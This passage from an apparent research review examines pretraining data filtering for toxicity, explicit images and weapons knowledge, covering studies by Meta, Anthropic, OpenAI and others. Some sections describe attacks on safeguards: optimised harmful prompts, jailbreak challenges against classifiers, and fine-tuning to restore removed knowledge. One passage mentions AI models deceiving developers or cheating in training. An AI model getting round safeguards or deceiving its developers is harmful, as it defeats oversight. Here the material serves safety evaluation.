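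One of the methods steers the model's internal state away from toxicity as it writes. It raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With another method, whose strength is adjustable, it was almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

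Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train the methods. Labellers unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so a classifier learns to associate words such as "gay" or "Muslim" with toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on the same labels would delete harmless text for the same reasons, although the size of the effect could be quite different.

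The experiment does not clearly support Meta's choice to deal with toxicity after pretraining, because safety tuning also relies on people's judgements about which answers are acceptable, and those judgements can have the same bias. It gives more reason to improve the labels than to leave toxic text in the corpus.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026) directly measures whose mentions harm filters remove, without training any models. It took samples of about 100,000 English web pages from a 2024 crawl, found the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each harm filter removed. Its "post-colonial" category covers people from former colonies and certain minorities in Western countries.

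| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Classifier used for Dolma | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity classifier used for the Pile | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |

Women lost the largest share of mentions under all five filters, and under four of them Western women lost the most. Some of this loss is intended, since the Western women whom the filters removed most often were pornographic actors, although that is not among the most common occupations of Western women in the samples. The losses also depend heavily on the filter. Perspective API removed only about one in 900 mentions of men and one in 770 of Western women, while the C4 word list removed one in 24 mentions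 of Western women.

The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. The Pile's classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. An experiment with one toxicity filter may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of another developer's filter.

Quality filters were bad at removing abuse. One that favours text resembling Wikipedia removed about 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the harm filters had flagged. Another, which favours pages popular on Reddit, removed 45% of all sentences but 31% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore increased the share of toxic sentences in the text, so Meta's unspecified cleaning of the Llama 2 data and Reflection's quality filters for Beam may have removed less abuse than one would expect.

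In 2022, OpenAI reported that filtering explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data had made the model depict women less often. OpenAI kept the filter and counteracted this effect by reweighting the remaining data, giving some images more influence in training to make up for similar ones that the filter had removed. Meta could have tried the same with text by giving more weight to harmless documents about the groups that a toxicity filter affects most.

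### Making a model safe afterwards

Meta's claim about safety tuning is the most surprising of the three, and Li and colleagues offer an explanation of how it could be true. A language model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

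entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| among all other concepts j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the unit-length directions for the two concepts. If the directions for toxicity and slang overlap by 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from slang. With less overlap, a developer can suppress toxicity without damaging much else.

The researchers first tested this idea in a tiny model that had to represent twelve features in four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. Their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8 as the researchers added more examples of them. Toxicity might likewise be more entangled in a model trained on clean text, where examples of it are rare.

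The researchers then tried several ways of making the Olmo models less toxic. One is steering, which finds the direction that separates toxic from harmless text in 30 attention heads and pushes the activations away from toxicity while the model writes. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, from 0 to 100.

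| Treatment | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering made it much worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering made it only slightly worse. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on this test and better at predicting text than the strongly steered clean model.

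The last two rows are closest to what Meta did. Both models received the same tuning data, and the one pretrained on some 4chan text ended up less toxic, by 11 points with DPO but by less than two with ordinary fine-tuning. This is consistent with Meta's claim but doesn't test it directly, because the researchers varied the pretraining data rather than the number of safety examples, and the tuning data was mostly general-purpose. Under steering, the benefit was greatest at 10% 4chan text and shrank beyond that.

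Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. The attack succeeded on 46% of prompts with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. With only 200 prompts, this difference could be due to chance.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested removing harmful documents from the training data of models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored each document from 0 to 5 for harm, using the higher of two classifiers' scores. They trained one model on all of the web text and another only on documents that scored 0. This filter is strict, and the researchers acknowledge that the combined classifiers also flag many harmless documents.

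Both models then received the same instruction tuning, including examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training. Afterward, the unfiltered model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the filtered one with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues attribute the filtered model's higher rate to its lack of exposure to harmful text.

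Models trained with and without the filter performed about equally well on nine general benchmarks, averaging 42.7% and 42.8% respectively. This differs from Longpre's finding about question answering, perhaps because the corpora and filters were different.

The result supports Meta's view that toxic data can help safety tuning, but a five-point difference without a margin of error is weak evidence. The rest of the experiment also suggests that Meta had a better option than keeping the toxic text unchanged. Replacing moderately harmful documents with versions rewritten to explain the dangers lowered compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it to 25.1%, and adding essays about why such requests are wrong reduced it to 20.0%. These models were trained on plenty of text about harmful subjects, but not on the original documents. The benefit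 may therefore have come from knowledge of the subject, which a developer can supply without abusive text.

### Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep toxic text and label it. In a method by Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), each passage in the training data starts with a statement that it is or is not toxic. The model learns which kind of text follows each label. When someone uses the model, the developer puts the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, and the model continues with text of that kind.

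Li and colleagues found that this method produced an average toxicity of 18.99 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.40 for the clean model without labels. On a second set of prompts, chosen because they had drawn toxic text from GPT-2, the averages were 30.09 and 31.15. The label may therefore do little to reduce toxicity when the prompt strongly encourages abusive text.

Google used labels in PaLM 2, a much more prominent model released in 2023. It added control tokens for toxicity to part of the pretraining data instead of removing the toxic passages. A control token is a special symbol that does the same job as the written label. Korbak and colleagues compared labelling with filtering in the same year and favoured labelling. According to Maini and colleagues' summary of that work, labelling during pretraining gave lower toxicity than fine-tuning did in models of around 100 million parameters.

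Maini and colleagues extended the idea by inserting a warning marker at random points in harmful training text, equal to about 5% of its length. As the finished model writes, a program checks how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the marker and discards the riskier half. Together with the rewritten documents, refusals and essays, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8% after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 30% when the marker was introduced only during instruction tuning. This is good evidence that a change to pretraining can last longer than the same change made later.

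Labelling leaves the knowledge in the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use the toxic label instead of the harmless one, or skip the program that checks for the marker. A developer with a closed model may accept this risk for abusive language in return for better detection, but labelling weapons information would give up the main advantage of filtering.

### Explicit and violent images

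*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments, on image generators. The lead author works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux generators. The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 8 million AI-generated images. A classifier had flagged 1.2% of the images as unsafe, for content such as nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. In further runs, the team deleted all the flagged images or duplicated them until they made up 5% or 9.6% of the data.

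Each model then produced 10,000 images, nine tenths of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe images. With no flagged images in the training data, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. This rose to 20.6% with flagged images at their original level, 25.5% when they made up 5% of the training data, and 26.4% at 9.6%. On ordinary prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, so filtering made a difference only on the prompts designed to elicit them. Standard measures of image quality did not get worse.

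The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the team put the same 96,000 flagged images into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. This suggests that a developer that triples its dataset and lets through three times as many unsafe images would face about the same level of risk.

Filtering had the most effect on nudity and sexual content and almost none on hate and self-harm. This fits OpenAI's argument in the GPT-4o system card that filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context. Most of the unsafe output also remained after filtering. Even when the team deleted every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a generator can compose unsafe pictures from harmless parts. Some developers separate pictures of children from adult content for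 the same reason.

The team trained two models at each of two sizes, one with the original 1.2% of flagged images and one without them. It then fine-tuned the smaller pair on about 3,000 attractive, entirely safe pictures. The table gives the percentage of unsafe output.

| Model | Filtered | Unfiltered | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 16.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| 3.6 billion parameters | 16.3 | 19.7 | 3.4 |
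| 1.2 billion, after fine-tuning | 25.3 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

This is a rare level 6 result, though a small one. The benefit of filtering was about the same in both model sizes, since sampling error alone could explain the change from 4.0 to 3.4. But two sizes cannot establish a trend, and the larger model is only three times the size of the smaller one.

Fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the filter's benefit. After fine-tuning, the filtered image generator was still slightly safer than the unfiltered one, whereas the filtered language model tested by Maini and colleagues was less safe than its unfiltered counterpart. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the language models had received safety training before the harmless fine-tuning and the image generators had not. The image experiment therefore cannot show whether filtering makes safety training harder.

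### Meta's reasons by model size

| Meta's reason | Supporting evidence | Model size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at tasks such as detecting hate speech | Longpre's experiment; Li and colleagues | 1–1.5 billion | Doses of toxic text far above Meta's 0.2% |
| Avoiding demographic erasure | *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*; *What Are They Filtering Out?* | 1.4 billion; no model trained | Depends on the filter; reweighting may correct it |
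| Fewer safety examples | Li and colleagues; Maini and colleagues | 1–1.7 billion | Nobody counted the examples needed |

The claim about detecting abuse is the best supported, because one group removed toxic text, another added it, and both reached the same result. The risk of erasure is real for strict filters and crude word lists, but it is a weak argument against light filtering. The claim about safety examples has only indirect support. Researchers found that some small models trained on toxic text were easier to make safe, but they did not find that these models needed fewer safety examples. Rewritten text also worked better than the original.

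None of the three reasons has been tested at frontier scale, and a much larger corpus could change the answer. The version of Olmo that responded best to steering was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text. The flagged documents in Llama 2's corpus contained up to about twice that, and current corpora are several times larger than Llama 2's. If a model needs a certain amount of toxic text to learn the concept, a frontier model might see enough in what a filter misses, and Meta's arguments about detection and safety tuning would be much weaker. If the share of toxic text matters instead, as the share of unsafe images did for the image generators, Meta's arguments could still hold.

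## Anthropic's experiment on removing weapons information

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they searched pretraining data for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, deleted what they found, and trained models from scratch on the remaining data. They used exam questions to test what the models knew. The effect of removing toxic text is harder to test because the aim is to change how a model behaves, and some experiments suggest that it can backfire. Anthropic presented its result as a success but has been less enthusiastic about filtering in later statements.

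### Choosing a classifier

Chen and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier, two of them in two versions.

| Classifier | How it judges a document | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following a written definition of harmful content | Very high |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well an ordinary model and a weapons specialist predict the document | Very high |
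| FastText | Counts words and word pairs | Very low |
| Named entities | Measures how densely listed names appear in the text | Lowest |

The fine-tuned and prompted classifiers rely on a written account of what is and is not allowed, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company uses a constitution to build the classifiers that guard Claude's conversations. That constitution sorts uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, clearly harmless, and permissible but related to weapons. Anthropic then generates artificial examples of all three and trains a classifier on them.

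The holdout-loss method compares how well two models predict a new document. One is an ordinary model, and the other is a "canary" that specialises in weapons text. The researchers made the canary either by training a model on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt. If the canary predicts the new document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful ones.

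To compare the classifiers, the researchers needed documents already known to be harmful or harmless. They had none, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmless documents were answers to chemistry and biology questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions, written by a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

They scored most of the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall, another name for the hit rate:

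F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. Flagging everything lowers precision, and flagging only the most obvious cases lowers recall, so neither produces a high score.

The prompted classifier, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier, whose model was much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lighter model of the time.

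A filter's F1 score depends on how common harmful documents are in the test, so a filter that scores 0.94 may do much worse in use. The classifier in the earlier invented example, with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, would score 0.94 on a test set that was half harmful. In the invented corpus, where only 4,000 documents in a million are harmful, it would score 0.41. Chen and colleagues checked real documents that their classifier had flagged and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove. That is reassuring about precision, but it doesn't show how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

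The researchers picked a classifier partly for how well it recognised answers to WMDP questions, and then used WMDP to measure what their models had learned. The filter may therefore be better at removing the facts WMDP covers than at removing other weapons information.

### A second check that made the filter worse

The researchers also tried to improve the fine-tuned classifier by combining it with others. Adding the list of names, so that either method could flag a document, did not consistently improve results. They take this as a sign that the classifier was already catching most of the documents that mention those names.

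Filtering with the prompted classifier as a second step failed. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. This approach should have been more promising, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score and running it takes a manageable amount of compute if it only processes what the first step flags.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the artificial ones used to test the classifiers. What counts as harmful may also be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples.

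Both explanations are plausible. An answer written for a WMDP question states the hazardous fact directly, while a real page may contain the same fact in the methods section of an ordinary virology paper. Claude might classify such a paper as legitimate science and put it back into the corpus. That would explain why the filter stopped working, but not why scores rose. The small rise may be due to chance or to the documents that replaced the deleted ones.

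This result shows that level 3 disclosures can mislead. If a developer had published only its classifiers' F1 scores, the worse filter would have looked like the better one.

### The paired training runs

The researchers pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples, so that a lower WMDP score could not be due to less training.

Anthropic measured harmful knowledge with the WMDP benchmark. It labels the result "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but WMDP has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons, so the experiment did not test whether the filter removed knowledge of them.

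Anthropic used five tests of harmless ability. The most important was natural science, measured with the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, because an overly strict weapons filter would probably damage that knowledge first. The others were MMLU as a whole, mathematics, code and prose.

For code and prose, the researchers measured perplexity. Because lower perplexity is better, they converted it to a score in which a higher number is better:

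score = 2 − (filtered perplexity ÷ unfiltered perplexity)

If filtering raised perplexity from 10 to 10.2, for example, the score would be 0.98. A score of 1 means the filter made no difference, as with the relative score for WMDP.

### From 33.7% to 30.8%

Chen and colleagues tested several thresholds and chose 0.939 for their main result. At that threshold, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the margin above chance by a third.

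If each model guessed at random among the four options whenever it had not learned the answer, the unfiltered model had learned about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model about 7.7%. Filtering therefore reduced an already small share by about a third.

Each accuracy has a stated uncertainty of ±0.4 points. The table shows how the reduction changes if both figures are off by that much in opposite directions.

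| | Smallest reduction | As reported | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered accuracy | 33.3% | 33.7% | 34.1% |
| Filtered accuracy | 31.2% | 30.8% | 30.4% |
| Unfiltered margin above chance | 8.3 points | 8.7 points | 9.1 points |
| Filtered margin above chance | 6.2 points | 5.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Reduction in margin | 25% | 33% | 41% |

Two errors are unlikely to be that large in opposite directions at once. If they are independent, combining them in the usual way gives a drop of 2.9 ± 0.6 points and a reduction of roughly 28% to 39%.

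Chen and colleagues do not explain what the ±0.4 represents. If it is a standard error, a 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from 22% to 44%. It probably does not reflect sampling error from the limited number of questions. That error would be around 0.8 points for an accuracy of about a third on the roughly 3,670 questions in the later version of WMDP, or more if the researchers left out the questions on cyberattack. The figure may instead reflect variation between repeated runs or prompts. In any case, the drop of 2.9 points is about five times its combined uncertainty, so the filter almost certainly had some effect on this test.

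The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers compared three filters and several thresholds on WMDP, then reported the chosen combination's result on the same test. This tends to overstate the effect, because the combination that scores best does so partly by luck. They could have avoided this by choosing the filter and threshold on half of the questions and reporting the result on the other half.

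The test could also understate the filter's effect. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets many of WMDP's biology questions right. If part of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin came from such tricks, filtering could not have removed that part, so it reduced real knowledge by more than a third.

### Harmless abilities

At the chosen threshold, filtering did not significantly reduce any of the five harmless abilities. Natural science, MMLU, code and prose also showed little or no decline at the other thresholds. The mathematics results were noisier, and filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others.

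There is no obvious reason why a weapons filter would make a model better at mathematics. The swings in scores more likely come from chance differences between training runs, which could affect the other tests too. "No significant drop" therefore means only that these tests did not detect a loss, and noisy tests can miss a fairly large one. The researchers also report results on harmless subjects relative to the unfiltered model. If that model was already weak at natural science, there was little knowledge for the filter to remove.

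The tests also mostly cover material taught to students. MMLU's biology questions would not show whether filtering had made a model less useful to a virologist, whose work is much closer to the deleted material.

### What the experiment shows about larger models

Chen and colleagues describe the model only as "medium" in size and do not disclose its parameter count or the amount of training data, so outsiders cannot tell how far its capabilities were from those of a 2025 Claude model. Its low WMDP score when trained on unfiltered data suggests it was much less capable, because capable models answer most of these questions correctly.

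The experiment reaches level 5 on the six-level scale but skips level 4, because the researchers don't disclose what share of the corpus they deleted. It does not reach level 6 because they report results for only one model size, and a result from one weak model cannot show whether the filter's effect would grow or shrink in a larger one.

The researchers do not claim to have trained any released Claude model this way. They also leave open whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or putting hazardous text in its prompt, and they recommend measuring how much of the reduction would remain after either attack.

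Anthropic also suggests using filtering to remove AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive its developers or cheat in training. A model trained without these papers might be less able to do these things and less inclined to try. The experiment did not test this idea.

### Jerry Wei's less favourable account

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had not adopted filtering as its answer to chemical and biological weapons. Researchers were arguing about his post on an online forum by January 2026. Wei acknowledged filtering's main advantage, which is that neither jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) nor stolen weights can reveal what the model never learned.

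But Wei wrote that removing only information directly related to these weapons had a relatively small effect on the model's abilities. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it effective would probably have meant deleting so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more research with tools instead of relying on what they have learned. He did not rule out filtering for subjects with few legitimate uses.

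Wei gave no figures, model sizes or test names, so his post is weak evidence of how well filtering works, though it is good evidence of why Anthropic made its decision. It does not necessarily contradict the August experiment. A drop of 2.9 points can be "relatively small" and still cut the margin above chance by a third, so Wei may have had that result in mind. He could also have been describing later experiments that Anthropic has not published.

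One of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* welcomed the post but asked for much more detail, including how much harmless knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, and whether Anthropic used a simple word list or several stages of filtering. The researcher also asked whether Anthropic tested the models with textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether it ran these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones.

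He also asked what Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with. In his own project, replacing deleted documents with extra general biology material had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues took their replacements from a larger pool of data but do not say whether they chose them by subject. If they did not, the trade-off Wei describes may be worse than it needs to be.

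To limit the effect on scientists, the same researcher proposed that a developer could pretrain one model on filtered data and release it to more than 99% of users, then train a copy on the deleted material and offer it to registered biologists. This answers part of Wei's objection, because those specialists would still have a model with the knowledge they need. It would not help students and doctors if an effective filter had to be broad enough to affect them too.

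Other commenters complained that several of Wei's claims were predictions. He had written that Anthropic could have made more progress with more effort, and they took this to mean that the company had stopped early. One suspected that it had moved on to cheaper safeguards. Another estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. If that is roughly right, Anthropic could easily afford the same comparison at several model sizes, even if it could not justify training a frontier model twice.

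Wei's defenders argued that even a perfect filter would not stop a model with tools from finding hazardous information on the web and reasoning about it. They argued that the developer would therefore still need to monitor what the model does, and that the filter would be unnecessary if the monitoring worked. The case for monitoring is convincing, but the claim that it makes the filter unnecessary assumes that monitoring is reliable. Anthropic concedes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. A filter could still help when monitoring fails, or when someone has stolen the weights and the developer can no longer monitor the model.

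Anthropic had better evidence for the safeguard it preferred, Constitutional Classifiers, which check users' prompts and the model's answers during a conversation. It had tested them against determined attackers, while Chen and colleagues had tested their filter only with exam questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight, and each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The challenge used earlier versions of the classifiers, and Anthropic warns that the smaller ones it deployed might be less robust.

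### Whether Anthropic filters Claude's training data for weapons information

One commenter in the forum discussion claimed, without citing a source, that Anthropic had already removed some CBRN material from the training data of Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025. According to the commenter, Anthropic was trying to keep the model below the threshold for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and did not clearly succeed.

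The claim is partly true. In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic says it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, which concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain CBRN weapons. The card's chapter on these weapons does not mention a pretraining filter. The safeguards listed in the two ASL-3 reports of May 2025 include classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting jailbreaks and vetting of trusted users, but not a pretraining filter.

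This is only weak evidence that Anthropic did not filter the data. The lists cover measures for controlling a model that may be dangerous, whereas a filter is meant to make the model less dangerous. The public version of the safeguards report also leaves out sensitive and proprietary details.

Opus 4's test results also leave it unclear whether Anthropic filtered its pretraining data. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but did much better than Sonnet 3.7 on long virology tasks. That pattern could come from a filter that removed facts but left general skills, or from chance. Anthropic warns that the grading of the 33 questions was unreliable.

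The way Anthropic tested Opus 4 supports Wei's point about tools. In one trial, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable but thought this result was too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3. The participants could use Claude's research tools, and Anthropic also gave the model search tools in its tests of knowledge. Under these conditions, deleting a fact from the pretraining data lowers the measured risk only if the model cannot look the fact up.

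Newer documentation is no clearer. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its data cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. "Classification" could mean a CBRN filter like the one in the experiment, or a classifier that detects badly written pages.

### Anthropic's research in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* with AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research. It cites the August experiment but calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because filtering produces a single model with fixed knowledge. To provide advanced virology to a vetted laboratory but to no one else, a developer would have to train two models, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive at the frontier. Anthropic does not discuss the cheaper option from the forum,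 which is to train a copy of the filtered model on the deleted data.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a different solution called GRAM, which adds a separate group of artificial neurons to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology texts, it can use its general knowledge, but only the virology neurons change. The developer can later delete those neurons, which removes most of what the model learned from the virology texts. With four subjects, the developer can set up the model in 16 ways after a single training run by keeping or deleting each group.

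The researchers judged GRAM against filtered models, so their experiments also provide evidence about filtering. In one test, they tried to restore the missing knowledge by training on a small amount of harmful data. Filtered models and GRAM models resisted this about equally well, whereas knowledge that had only been suppressed after training came back easily. This partly answers a question that Chen and colleagues left open.

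The researchers also compared the methods at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and the gap between models with and without the sensitive knowledge grew as the models got larger. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study of removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, likewise reports that filtering is more effective for larger models.

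The growing gap is a level 6 result, but AE Studio points out that the researchers measured it relative to a baseline model and adjusted it for computation, and that larger models are still better in absolute terms. As a made-up example, suppose that a small filtered model predicts virology text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a fifth of the computation, and a large filtered model does as well as an unfiltered one trained with a fiftieth. The filter has set the large model back further. But if the large model's training run used 10,000 times as much computation as the small one's, a fiftieth of the large run is still 1,000 times as much as a fifth of the small run. The large filtered model would know far more virology, and its absolute knowledge is what matters to someone planning an attack.

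The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model. The researchers had an easier task than Chen and colleagues, who tried to remove weapons information and keep the science around it, because they removed whole fields, such as virology and nuclear physics. Removing whole fields is closer to the broad filtering that Wei thought would harm scientists too much.

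## Comparisons between released models: gpt-oss and Muse Spark

The model in Anthropic's experiment answered only a third of the WMDP questions correctly, even when trained on unfiltered data. OpenAI and Meta have published biology results for much more capable models whose pretraining data they say they filtered. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. Both companies compared their model with other finished models, and neither reports training an unfiltered control.

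### Two changes to the biology in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight reasoning model with 116.8 billion parameters, of which it uses 5.1 billion for each token. OpenAI pretrained it on trillions of tokens of text, mainly about science, code and general knowledge, and changed the biology content of that text in two ways.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data and also used less of certain datasets. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes only the filtering. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) filters to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". This wording suggests that GPT-4o had separate filters for weapons information, which was unclear from GPT-4o's own card. OpenAI does not disclose how much of gpt-oss's data the filters removed, or whether it updated them for newer text. The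 gpt-oss data ran to June 2024, eight months later than GPT-4o's.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that the company downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. Unlike the filter, this reduced the model's exposure to everything in those datasets, including any ordinary cell biology. The paper does not name the datasets or state what share of gpt-oss's biology data came from them.

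### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI's closed model o4-mini did not have the same downsampling. It performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests such as AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If downsampling the biology data weakened gpt-oss in biology, it should therefore have done worse than o4-mini on biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same further training against refusals that they gave gpt-oss, so that refusals would not hide what it could answer. The two models then did about equally well on biology. The researchers concluded that pretraining filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

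That conclusion is too broad. The chart caption's narrower claim, that the downsampling had no substantial effect, is more accurate. The paper does not state whether o4-mini had the same CBRN filter as gpt-oss, though it may well have, since OpenAI had built the filter for GPT-4o, an earlier model. If it did, both models lacked the same hazardous documents, and comparing them cannot show the effect of removing those documents. If it did not, the result is more discouraging for filtering, because gpt-oss did not fall behind despite losing both the hazardous documents and part of its biology data.

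gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini are also less alike than the comparison requires. According to the gpt-oss model card, gpt-oss-120b only approaches o4-mini on the main general tests. On a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, it averages 81.3% to o4-mini's 85.2%. But it beats o4-mini by a significant margin on HealthBench, which tests conversations about health. Other differences between the models can evidently shift scores several points either way, enough to hide a moderate loss of biology knowledge. GPQA also includes biology questions, so choosing a comparison model with a similar GPQA score partly matches the two models on the biology knowledge being compared.

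The biology tests may not be sensitive enough either. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their tests have confidence intervals several percentage points wide. In TroubleshootingBench, one of the tests in the paper, models identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. They answered 52 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, although comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise. Specialists wrote the questions from procedures they had used themselves and that cannot be found online. The test is therefore a good measure of practical understanding but a poor way to detect documents missing from the training data.

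### Why halving a dataset is a weak test of filtering

Halving a dataset removes far less knowledge than deleting everything on a subject. If a developer keeps each document with a probability of one half, a fact that appears in only one document has a 50% chance of surviving. That chance rises to about 97% for a fact in five documents and 99.9% for a fact in ten. Other copies may also remain in general web text that the developer did not downsample.

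A developer can also downsample a dataset by training on it fewer times. Reflection, for example, trained Beam on its scientific and technical material about twice on average. Halving the number of passes would keep every document, but the model would see each one about once. The OpenAI paper does not specify which kind of downsampling the company used.

A CBRN filter is meant to remove every copy of a hazardous fact, although some copies will get past it. The o4-mini comparison would probably have shown little difference even if complete removal worked very well. It does suggest that training a model on somewhat less biology of every kind would not make it much less capable of dangerous biology.

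The same result suggests that this downsampling did little harm to the model's useful abilities. Most of the paper's biology tests use harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous skills, so a model that did worse on them would also have been less useful to ordinary biologists. The strong HealthBench score is consistent with this, but it doesn't show what gpt-oss would have scored without the downsampling.

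### What extra training might give an attacker

Wallace and colleagues also suggest that attackers may gain little in the short term by training gpt-oss on more biology data. If o4-mini's extra biology data gave it no advantage, adding similar data to gpt-oss should not help much either.

The argument works for ordinary biology, but an attacker would choose documents for a purpose. The same researchers say in their discussion of the study's limits that restoring the documents removed by the CBRN filter might increase the model's capability further. Both suggestions could be right if the downsampled datasets contained mostly material that gpt-oss could learn elsewhere, while the filtered documents contained facts that it could not. In that case, the filter would have limited the model's capability in a way that the downsampling did not.

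OpenAI could have tested this by training one copy of gpt-oss on the removed documents and another on the same amount of ordinary biology text. A larger gain from the removed documents would have been evidence that the filter had kept useful hazardous knowledge out of the model.

OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate its worst-case risk and found that it still performed worse overall than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. This supports the decision to release gpt-oss, but it does not show whether the filter contributed to this result, because OpenAI had no unfiltered version to fine-tune and test in the same way.

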